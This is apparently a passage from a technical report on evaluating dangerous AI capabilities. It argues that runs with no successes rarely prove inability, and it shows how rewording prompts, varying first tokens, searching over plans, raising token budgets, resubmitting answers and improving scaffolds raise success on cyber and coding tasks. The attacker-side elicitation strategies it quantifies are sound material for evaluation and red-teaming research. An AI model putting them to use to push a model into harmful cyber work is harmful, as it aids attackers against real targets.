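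However, many dangerous tasks may be impossible for a given model, and a run with no successes can never rule this out, because the lower bound on the success rate is then zero. In the data from Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B had no successes in 10,000 samples on 87 of 140 CodeContests problems. If the evaluator initially gives a 50% chance that the task is impossible and otherwise considers all success rates equally likely, 30 failures reduce the chance of success over 1,000 further attempts to 3%. If the success rates of possible tasks are instead concentrated near zero, as in the earlier example with b = 0.3, the chance is 16%. The same 30 failures are therefore compatible with anything from 3% to 97%, depending on assumptions that the evaluator cannot test with these runs. A developer who wants to rely on the low figure needs separate evidence that the model cannot do the task, such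 as an analysis of how the attempts failed.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that critics are too dismissive of clean safety benchmarks, which are weak evidence about rare harms but strong evidence about common ones. Kaur measures evidence by how far a result should shift the odds between a higher and a lower rate. Thirty failed attempts shift the odds between 20% and 10% by a factor of about 34 in favour of the lower rate, but the odds between 0.3% and 0.15% by a factor of only 1.05. An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal from 30 runs about an attacker who will try two or three times. For an attacker who will try many times, Kaur's analysis favours better elicitation over more runs, because one failed trial of a method that usually succeeds on unsafe models and rarely on safe ones can provide more evidence than thousands of routine prompts.

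A small number of failures can also support a stronger bound if an attacker must complete the task's steps in order. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test in which a model started from a prepared position at each of four milestones and failed all ten runs at every one. If any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, completing the task takes four successes in a row. The 40 failures then show, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completion stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the attacker keeps the progress made before a failure, the same failures support that bound for only 10 attempts.

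Both figures assume that no other route leads to the goal and that the model does no better from positions it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones. The second assumption may not hold. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone tests underestimated how often models completed the whole task.

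## Changing the prompt instead of drawing another sample

Thirty failed runs put a bound on the success rate of the evaluator's prompt. An attacker whose prompt keeps failing will usually reword it, and the new wording may have a different success rate. The thirty failures are only indirect evidence about that rate. Rewording probably takes less effort than anything else an attacker can do, except trying the same prompt again. How much it helps the attacker depends on how much success rates vary between wordings and how good the evaluator's prompt already was.

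### Two levels of chance

An attacker can word a request for the same task in many ways. Let q(x) be the per-attempt success rate under wording x. The result of an attempt depends on both the wording the attacker happens to write and the model's randomness on that run. Resampling one prompt captures only the model's randomness. An evaluator who runs one wording 10,000 times will estimate its q(x) very precisely but learn almost nothing about the success rates of other wordings.

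Suppose an attacker draws N wordings at random from a pool and runs each of them M times. Under a wording with success rate q, all M runs fail with probability (1 − q)^M. The attacker fails overall only if this happens for every one of the N wordings, so the probability of no success at all is

(E[(1 − q)^M])^N

where E means the average over the pool. An attacker who picks one wording at random and resamples it k times has N = 1 and M = k, and fails with probability E[(1 − q)^k]. An attacker who writes a fresh wording for each of k attempts has N = k and M = 1, and fails with probability (E[1 − q])^k.

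Jensen's inequality tells us which of these is smaller. For a function whose graph curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power k is such a function, so

E[(1 − q)^k] ≥ (E[1 − q])^k

and k fresh wordings succeed at least as often as k samples of one randomly chosen wording. The two are equal only if k is 1 or every wording in the pool has the same success rate. Take a pool in which half the wordings always work and half never do. Two runs of one random wording succeed half the time, because the second run always repeats the result of the first. Two fresh wordings succeed three-quarters of the time.

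An attacker who rewords the prompt for each attempt can do better over k attempts than one who resamples a single wording, even if the new wordings are no better on average. Both have the same chance on a single attempt, but an attacker who resamples a bad wording is stuck with it for all k attempts.

The gap can be very large. Suppose 90% of wordings never succeed and the other 10% succeed 30% of the time, so the average success rate over the pool is 3%. The table shows how an attacker's results from 100 attempts depend on how the attempts are divided among wordings.

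| Wordings | Samples of each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 19% |
| 5 | 20 | 41% |
| 10 | 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 5 | 82% |
| 50 | 2 | 93% |
| 100 | 1 | 95% |

In this model, spreading a fixed number of attempts over more wordings never lowers the chance of success. Drawing more samples from a single random wording barely helps. The chance is still 10% with 1,000 samples, because nine in ten wordings never work.

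An evaluator who tests this model with one wording has a 90% chance of picking a useless one, in which case every run fails. After 1,000 failures, the usual binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 0.3% per attempt, or 26% for an attacker who makes 100 attempts. That bound is correct for the wording tested, whose real success rate is zero, but an attacker who tries 100 fresh wordings succeeds 95% of the time. More runs with the same wording make the bound more precise but also more misleading, because after 10,000 runs the bound for 100 attempts falls to 3% while the attacker's chance is still 95%.

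If the evaluator had used a different wording for each of the 1,000 runs, about 30 runs would have succeeded. If all 1,000 had failed, the 0.3% bound would have applied to the average success rate across the pool of wordings, and so to any attacker who draws from the same pool. It would not have applied to an attacker who writes better prompts than the evaluator or already has a good one.

### When a good wording is known

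The inequality compares fresh wordings with a wording chosen at random. An attacker who knows a wording with a success rate above the pool's average does better by resampling it than by trying fresh ones. In the example, ten samples of a wording that works 30% of the time succeed at least once 97% of the time, while ten fresh wordings do so only 26% of the time.

An attacker who starts with no good wording can try new ones until one succeeds, then resample that one. In the example, the first success takes about 33 attempts on average, and after that nearly one attempt in three works. The attacker needs a verifier to notice the first success. Resampling doesn't help someone who needs to succeed only once, but someone who wants to repeat the attack or pass the prompt on to others has to do the search only once.

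Evaluators usually try several prompts and improve them before they measure pass@k. After a thorough search, the score may well be higher than a careless attacker would achieve, but a score measured on the first prompt that came to mind could be far lower than a careful attacker would achieve. The value of k is the same in both cases, so a reader also needs to know how the evaluator searched for the prompt.

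The search doesn't have to take many runs. With 200 runs, an evaluator in the example could try 20 wordings ten times each and would see at least one success 87% of the time, compared with 10% for 200 runs of a single randomly chosen wording. Any remaining runs could go to whichever wording did best. Attackers can automate the same process, such as by having an agent refine its own prompt, as Wei and colleagues did on cyber tasks.

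All of this depends on made-up numbers. If success rates varied little between wordings, the two sides of the inequality would be nearly equal, and an evaluator could safely ignore the problem.

### How much success rates vary between wordings

The most direct measurement is in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance* (2025). Dalal, Segal and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. For each model, they took one programming problem and one capture-the-flag challenge, had the model write 30 variants of each, and ran every variant 50 times. The programming variants kept the underlying problem but changed the story, phrasing and variable names. For example, one version was about tiling a royal causeway and another was about painting an interstellar vessel. Cybersecurity professionals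 checked that the variants were about as hard as the originals, and the researchers dropped those that were not.

In all four experiments, success rates varied significantly more between variants than they would by chance with 50 runs per variant if wording made no difference (p < 0.0005). For comparison, Dalal and colleagues also added hints to 25 variants of a programming problem. The average success rate was 60% without a hint, 68% with a one-sentence hint and 87% with a step-by-step guide. The three ranges overlapped a good deal, with some wordings without a hint doing better than others with one, so a favorable choice of story could help about as much as a short hint.

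This result should be applied cautiously to inability arguments, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose challenges that the models solved some of the time. Inability arguments rely on tasks that the model never solved, and the experiment doesn't show whether rewording the prompt would lead it to solve any of those. Second, the capture-the-flag variants changed more than the prompt. The model rewrote the vulnerable application itself, giving it a different purpose and design while keeping the same flaw. An attacker can't redesign a real target this way, only describe it differently.

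Dalal and colleagues have a theorem that covers tasks with a success rate of zero. They assume that each variant's success rate equals the original's plus a random amount between −w and w, cut off at 0 and 1. If the original never succeeds, half the variants also never succeed, and the others succeed at rates of up to w. The average is then w/4, and the chance that k variants include a success is 1 − (1 − w/4)^k. With w = 0.2, ten variants include a success 40% of the time and a hundred do so 99% of the time, while repeating the original never works. When the original always succeeds, using variants is almost as reliable as repeating it, since all k of them fail with probability (w/4)^k. The result is lopsided because the cut-off means that variants of a wording that never succeeds can't do worse than the original.

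We think this result is useful for showing how the benefit arises, but it gives a developer little reason to expect the benefit on a particular task. The result depends on the assumption that half of all rewordings have some chance of success. That assumption is false if the model cannot do the task at all, and a developer who has seen only failures cannot rule that out.

The method helped on ordinary programming tasks. Dalal and colleagues compared k attempts at the original problem with one attempt at each of k unchecked variants that the model wrote itself. The variants did better on problems from APPS, a public benchmark, even though the models may have memorised some of the originals, which would favour repeated attempts at them. The variants did better by a clear margin on a private set of problems.

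Wording can also affect whether a model agrees to help at all. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that one can describe refusals in several open-weight models well by separating variation between prompts from variation between samples of the same prompt.

### Why resampling can get stuck

One explanation for these differences is that a model commits early in its answer, based on superficial features of the prompt. To study this, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained two small models to solve puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of equations that forms two chains starting from the same variable. Only one chain leads to the answer, and the model has to choose between them at its first step. As training went on, the models became highly confident in their first step whether or not it was correct. When the researchers reordered the equations,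 which leaves the problem unchanged, the models could switch to the other chain.

Resampling is a poor way to correct a confident wrong choice because the model will make the same choice on most runs. Changing the order of the equations can reverse that choice immediately. Much as in the example above, some wordings almost never succeed and others succeed quite reliably.

Training also made the problem worse. As it continued, the chance of success on one attempt kept rising, while the chance over many attempts rose at first and then fell. The decline disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues removed the blind choice by training on solutions that worked backwards from the answer or that explained why one chain was correct. Their models had about half a billion and one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the effect may be weaker in large models. If it carries over, extra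 training could raise a model's pass@1 while making resampling a worse guide to what the model can still do when prompted differently.

### Varied prompts against higher temperature

Raising the temperature also makes attempts more varied, and could raise a wording's success rate from zero to slightly above it. If a higher temperature produced as much useful variety as rewording, there would be little need to reword.

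Wang and colleagues raised pass@100 on a set of Python problems by varying the instructions. On HumanEval, they compared varied instructions with a fixed prompt, running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at five temperatures from 0 to 1.4. Higher temperatures helped both. The best pass@100 with varied instructions was 2.6% above the best with the fixed prompt. When each prompt included a different idea for solving the problem, supplied by a second model, the advantage was 1.3%.

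These gains are small, but the fixed prompt had left little room for improvement, since it already solved 91% of the problems within 100 attempts at a temperature of 0.6. On a sample of 100 problems from MATH, adding ideas from four different models raised the share solved from 73% to 79% at the same temperature. The gain on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, was larger, from 78.5% to 87%, but we put less weight on it because a model that merely varies its guesses will eventually pick the right option if it has 100 attempts.

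Simple rephrasing also worked. Wang and colleagues had four models restate each HumanEval problem before solving it. They tried three ways of generating the restatements, and the best one for each model raised pass@10 by between 6.5% and 13.7%. Translating the problem into Chinese and back raised GPT-4o-mini's pass@10 by 5.7%.

Varying the prompt helps only if the variation is relevant to the task. Adding lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" to the Python problems slightly lowered pass@100. In another experiment, the researchers compared additions ranging from baking tips to exact repetition of the question. Ideas for solving the problem worked best, while the two extremes gave no improvement and sometimes lowered performance.

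They also varied the number of ideas while keeping the type of prompt the same. Using one idea throughout did noticeably worse than spreading the attempts over 50 or 100 ideas. The two-level model predicts this, since an attacker who repeats a single idea is resampling one wording.

Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns the share of a set of tasks that remains unsolved under repeated sampling. With a fixed prompt, this share eventually levels off at the share of tasks that the prompt can never solve. Varying the prompt can only lower that level, to the share that no prompt in the pool can solve, and the unsolved share approaches it faster. The theorem requires that the prompts differ in their success rates and that none does much worse overall than the original, which is why irrelevant additions to the prompt don't help.

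They advise using varied prompts mainly with weaker models, because the gains shrink as models get stronger. But an inability argument depends on the tasks a model still fails. In their own results, with ideas drawn from several models, the number of HumanEval problems still unsolved after 100 attempts fell from 15 to 6 for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, from 9 to 4 for the 32-billion version and from 6 to 3 for the 72-billion version. The percentage gain in problems solved is smaller for the largest model because it had already solved nearly all of them, but varied prompts still halved the number it failed.

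But these counts are very small, and the largest model gained nothing when it used only its own ideas, so the effect may have come partly from knowledge supplied by the other models. There is little evidence on more recent models, though Wang and colleagues found a 7.4% gain in pass@100 on APPS for Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, when it worked through each problem step by step.

### Changing the first word of the answer

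Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison but changed the start of the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. For each attempt, they picked one of the eight most probable first tokens at random and let the model continue from there. Someone who runs an open-weight model can do this easily. They compared this method with ordinary sampling at temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using two small models at several points during training.

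Early in training, varying the first token worked clearly better than raising the temperature. After one pass through the training data, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model had a pass@8 of 73% with varied first tokens, 62% at a temperature of 1.3 and 23% at 1.6. By the eighth pass, the three figures were 73%, 72% and 71%. Raising the temperature caught up similarly on the other model. With 64 attempts after eight passes, a temperature of 1.3 was slightly ahead of varied first tokens, at 80% against 79%.

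With a fully trained model and many attempts, a high temperature did about as well. The comparison also covered only two temperatures, both high, so a carefully chosen one might have closed the gap earlier. An evaluator who has tuned the temperature for the number of attempts, as Chen and colleagues recommended, has probably already gained some of the benefit of this kind of change.

The first word mattered more in models trained to reason at length. Nguyen and colleagues tested several models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Starting the reasoning with "Okay" tended to produce long answers in which the model checked its own work, while "To" tended to produce short, direct ones. Forcing the model to begin with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60% on arithmetic in unusual number bases, but the longer reasoning made answers to questions about capital cities worse.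 No single opening was best for every task, so an evaluator who uses one for a whole benchmark will understate performance on some tasks.

### Searching over plans

Rewording a prompt is an indirect way to get a model to approach a problem differently. A different team, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), used a more direct method in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. They had noticed that repeated samples often contained the same mistaken idea with small changes to the code.

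The researchers first tested how much success depends on the plan. GPT-4o-mini wrote five short solution plans for each of 75 programming problems, chosen because it solved them sometimes but not always. It then made 25 attempts to carry out each of the 375 plans. Once the plan was fixed, success rates moved towards 0% or 100%, so a good plan nearly always led to a working program and repeated attempts at a bad one nearly always failed.

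This is the two-level model with plans in place of wordings, except that resampling the original prompt can produce a new plan on every run. But the model keeps producing the same few plans, so a method that widens the range can do better than even a large number of ordinary samples.

PlanSearch asks the model for several observations about a problem, then for further observations based on each one and each pair. The model turns each resulting set into a plan, writes a second plan assuming the first is wrong, and converts both into code. On competitive programming problems published between May and September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% with one ordinary attempt, 55.6% with 200 ordinary attempts, and 77.0% with 200 PlanSearch attempts. An evaluator who used only ordinary resampling would have concluded that the model could not solve about 44% of the problems, when it could solve nearly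 half of those with PlanSearch.

Despite this improvement, PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single attempt, because it spread the attempts over many ideas, most of them wrong. Each attempt also used more computation than an ordinary one, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared the methods at equal compute, if the total compute was large enough.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. On o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, ordinary resampling reached 90.8% with 200 attempts, and PlanSearch added only half a percentage point. Such models consider alternative approaches within a single run, so outside help with planning adds less. Current models all have much stronger reasoning, so we expect evaluators to gain little from PlanSearch today. The point about fixed ideas probably still applies to problems hard enough that the model keeps misjudging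 them.

### Building on earlier attempts

In the sampling discussed so far, the model never sees its earlier attempts. An attacker could show it those attempts and ask for something different, which should keep it from repeating itself. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, tested this on four recent open-weight models, each with extended reasoning on and off (eight configurations). They compared chains of attempts, in which the model sees its earlier ones, with the same number of independent attempts. The chains had 20 attempts for designing molecules and five for each of the other four tasks.

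Unlike pass@k, their measure counts how many different useful results a set of attempts produces, for instance how many distinct chemical structures meet a specification, or what fraction of the known faults in a set of programs the model's tests expose.

| Task | Average change from chaining | Range | Configurations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | +16.0% | −22.0% to +46.5% | 6 of 8 |
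| Repairing software vulnerabilities | −11.5% | −30.2% to −0.9% | 0 of 8 |
| Writing tests that expose bugs | +0.7% | −2.9% to +5.4% | 4 of 8 |
| Listing possible diagnoses | −7.9% | −15.4% to +0.6% | 1 of 8 |
| Finding evidence for an answer | +8.3% | +3.9% to +13.6% | 8 of 8 |

The results are mixed, and they were worst for repairing vulnerabilities, the task closest to cybersecurity. The prompt showed the model its earlier patches and required a materially different one. Every configuration produced fewer distinct working repairs this way than with independent attempts. For diagnosis, asking for new suggestions made each list considerably less accurate. This is probably because the model had no way to identify which of its earlier answers were right, so an instruction to avoid repeating them steered it away from good answers as well as bad ones.

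That problem should matter less for an attacker who has had no success yet, since every earlier answer is worth avoiding. The experiment doesn't show whether chaining raises the chance of a first success, because a method can produce fewer different successes and still be more likely to produce at least one. Le Bronnec and Yokota never told the models whether an attempt had worked, and in the repair task the models could not run the program, so the results don't cover attackers who learn from error messages.

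Raising the temperature was more dependable. In separate tests with independent attempts, increasing it from 0.6 to 1.2 raised the number of different useful results in 38 of 40 comparisons. The quality of individual attempts fell in 25 of those 38, the same trade-off Chen and colleagues found with Codex.

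## Longer runs, tools and scaffolding

Even a well-worded prompt fails if the run stops before the model can finish the task. Evaluators give each run a token budget to keep costs down and results comparable, and they record a failure if the budget runs out first. An attacker who is paying for the tokens can choose a much larger budget.

If each run is limited to b tokens, the per-attempt success rate in the pass@k formula becomes F(b), the chance that a single run succeeds within b tokens. Repetition can make up for a low F(b), but if no run can finish the task within b tokens, F(b) is zero and so is pass@k for every k. For example, if a task needs 30 million tokens, fifteen runs capped at 2 million each will all fail, even though they use 30 million in total, because each run starts from the beginning.

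A cyber range called The Last Ones comes close to this case. It has about 20 machines and 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete solutions, in April 2026. With 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the range twice as often as the original, and AISI reports that GPT-5.5 matched the original's 3 in 10. Under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens for narrow tasks, all of these models would almost certainly have failed to finish the range, however many runs they had.

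### Larger budgets in cyber tests

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported results from a study with Irregular. AISI raised its budget to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the model). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 onwards used the extra tokens better than older models did. The average success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

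An attacker could easily afford these budgets. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost up to $20 on most hard challenges and close to $100 on a few.

The 8% figure doesn't prove that those tasks are impossible with 10 million tokens, because AISI made too few runs per task to rule out a low success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the 5% rate applied to every task, 25 short runs would use the same 50 million tokens and solve 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for one long run. But if the model always solved one task in twenty within 2 million tokens and never solved the others, 25 short runs would still solve only 5%.

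Some evidence suggests that many tasks need a minimum number of tokens. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the latter from the research non-profit METR. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and more efficient models could lower the minimum. But if the trend holds, a fixed token budget rules out the longest tasks first, and these often matter most in a safety case.

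The token budget can have a large effect on a headline result. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models at the time had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length at the same success rate was about 14 hours. A developer whose inability argument sets its threshold between these two lengths could pass or fail depending on the budget alone.

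A more recent example is AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack path. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped that run after about 3% of the tokens it needed. Even the fastest run cost about $50, which at the same price per token is over 20 million tokens. An evaluator using the 2.5 million cap would very probably have reported a pass@12 of zero.

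The models in that test faced no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave them an easier start than AISI had intended. However, Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve on these results.

Some models fail even with a large budget. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, although it had 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Still, cost is a weak reason to assume that runs with open-weight models will be short. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with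 GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An attacker can also combine long runs with repetition. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for very short runs, which rarely succeed, and falls as the budget for each run grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who can restart freely would do best to stop each run near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and try again.

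### How a model uses a longer run

Extra tokens help only if the scaffold lets the model use them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) combined large budgets with two other simple scaffold changes and varied the feedback models received.

One change is context compaction, which lets a run continue far beyond the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. A long run fills the window with old commands and their results, and compaction replaces the earlier part of this history with a summary that the model writes. The summary may leave out something the model needs later. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Compaction also saves tokens, because the model rereads its history at every step and the budget counts what it reads as well as what it writes.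 With a history of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 2.5 million allows at most 25 steps.

The other change is letting the model resubmit. Many tests end a run when the model gives its first answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers, and after each one they sent a standard message inviting the model to refine its approach or try a different one. To avoid wasting tokens, they had a second model end the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

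Feedback determines how useful resubmission is. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, called oracle feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned. A fully correct answer ended the run under oracle feedback.

Tools also provide feedback. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, the models could run commands and Python code, so they could test an idea before submitting it. An attacker's model has the same advantage if it can try an exploit on a copy of the target.

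McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They ran each model five times per task in each of the two feedback conditions. They also reanalysed existing AISI results on two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. Those results had five runs per task, with oracle feedback only. The gain in the table is the average improvement, in percentage points, from the highest budget typical of published evaluations to the largest budget in the study.

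| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
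| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | not estimated | 50 million | still rising for all 10 models |
| The Last Ones | 1 | not estimated | 100 million | still rising for 3 of 5 models |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The cyber results are more relevant here. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that budget are a lower bound on what they can do.

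Newer models generally solved more of the tasks and did so more consistently. Most of the newly solved tasks in TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag benchmarks were hard ones. Newer models also used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks, but this reduction was less consistent than the increase in tasks solved. Testing with a budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore miss more of what this year's model can do.

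Resubmission helped on all five main benchmarks, adding between 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Oracle feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools for checking their answers. Later submissions on that benchmark added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback helped somewhat on SWE-Bench Pro and had no significant effect on final success on the other three. The scores give credit for any correct answer in the run, so those without feedback are realistic only if someone could pick out that answer afterwards.

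### One long run against ten short ones

With a total budget of B tokens, an evaluator can make one run of B tokens (serial use) or ten runs of B/10 tokens each (parallel use). If F(b) is the probability that a run of b tokens succeeds, ten short runs are better when 1 − (1 − F(B/10))^10 is greater than F(B). For example, if a short run succeeds 5% of the time, ten of them succeed at least once about 40% of the time, so the long run is better only if it succeeds more often than that.

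McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on their five main benchmarks. The scores below are averages across the six models at each benchmark's largest budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, they compared one run of 5 million tokens with ten of 500,000. The last column shows the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Gain | Ten runs do better from |
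|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 0.501 | 0.784 | 0.283 | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | 0.189 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 0.063 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.028 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 0.028 | 23–30 million |

Parallel runs helped most on questions that the model answers from knowledge and reasoning alone, where starting over loses little and may lead to a different line of thought. On the other three benchmarks, the model works in a computer environment and builds up progress that a new run discards. One long run did better on these until the total budget was large enough for each short run to make useful progress.

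Parallel runs helped newer models less on all five benchmarks, although six models are too few to establish a firm trend. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one on FrontierMath, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench.

The large gains are less impressive than they look, because the single long run and the ten short runs had equal token budgets but probably didn't use the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the check for repeated answers ended 98% of the runs without feedback, and less than 2% used up their tokens. A single long run therefore often stopped early, while the ten short runs had ten chances to begin again. Part of the gain may come from this rule for ending runs.

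The 0.283 gain on HealthBench is probably too high because of grading errors. A small language model graded the answers. Compared with two stronger models, it scored 17% of answers too high and 18% too low by more than 0.20. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but pass@10 counts only the best of ten results, so it rises with errors in the tested model's favour and ignores the others. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader almost never marked a wrong answer as correct, so that result is more reliable.

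The researchers did not compare serial and parallel runs on the cyber tasks. Those tasks are more like TerminalBench than like exam questions, which suggests that many short runs would be a poor substitute for long ones there too. An attacker can also make several long runs, since ten runs of 50 million tokens cost about $100 at $10 each.

### When more tokens make little difference

SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are the main exceptions to the pattern. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost doubling the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. But 16 million is already the top of the typical range, which starts at about 473,000. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Models needed a large token budget for software work, and the published evaluations with the largest budgets already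 provided it.

The result is clearer on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. The models had no tools and no way to test their advice. They did gain 14 points from submitting several answers, which suggests that they benefited from a few different attempts but little from longer work on any one of them. A different scaffold, such as one that let the models look things up, might change this.

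The strongest contrary evidence in cybersecurity comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by a group of national AI institutes. The institutes tested two unnamed open-weight models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, with ten runs per task. Doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate, even though about 81% of its failed runs had reached the lower limit. Both models had passed the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

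The transcripts help explain why. In 28.9% of its runs, Model E got stuck and repeated the same command three or more times in a row, and a larger budget mostly prolonged this. The other model, F, usually gave up well before the limit. Hitting a token limit is therefore poor evidence that the limit caused the failure, and the evaluator has to raise the limit and see whether success improves.

This result is weaker evidence against AISI's than it first appears, because Seah and colleagues doubled the budget only once, while AISI and Irregular's result depended on a fivefold increase from a higher starting point. Both models were also weak, with success rates of around 10% on Cybench. AISI had found that older models gained less from extra tokens, and the same may be true of weaker ones. The result still shows that a developer can sometimes support an inability argument by measuring success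 at several budgets and finding that it has stopped rising.

### Changing the tools and the scaffold

The best before-and-after comparison with a single model is now two years old. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit Palisade Research, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 85 tasks from InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking challenges. Google DeepMind had reported in March 2024 that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 tasks from the same set, and took this as a sign of low ability.

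| GPT-4o's set-up | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 1 | 26 of 85 (30%) |
| Original scaffold | 10 | 43 of 85 (50%) |
| New scaffold | 5 | 79 of 85 (92%) |

Ten attempts with the original scaffold solved 17 tasks that a single run had missed. The new scaffold solved another 36 in five attempts. Resampling revealed some of the missed ability, but the original scaffold's limits applied to every run.

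The original scaffold allowed ten actions, showed the model only its last five actions and their results, and cut each result to 500 characters. Models often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Turtayev and colleagues gave the model its full history and more turns, and installed programs it had tried to use. They also used a feature that kept its commands in the correct format, and had it write down a thought before each action and make a plan partway through.

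The researchers then tested a slightly stronger version, in which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the plan, by changing one part at a time. The full version solved 81 tasks. It solved 73 without the formatting feature, 77 with ten turns instead of thirty, and 78 when either the planning step or the extra programs were removed. No single part accounts for most of the improvement, so an evaluator who tried these changes separately could easily conclude that scaffolding hardly matters. A more elaborate method that explored several possible courses of action did no better than the simple design.

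Memorised answers could have inflated these scores, because the challenges come from a public website. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them on tasks that appeared very easy. But GPT-4o had the same training under both scaffolds, so memorisation doesn't easily explain why the scores differed. Turtayev and colleagues also describe an earlier case, Google's Project Naptime from 2024. Its improved agent raised the score on Meta's tests of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, from 5% to 100%, and on tests of more advanced memory flaws from 24% to 76%.

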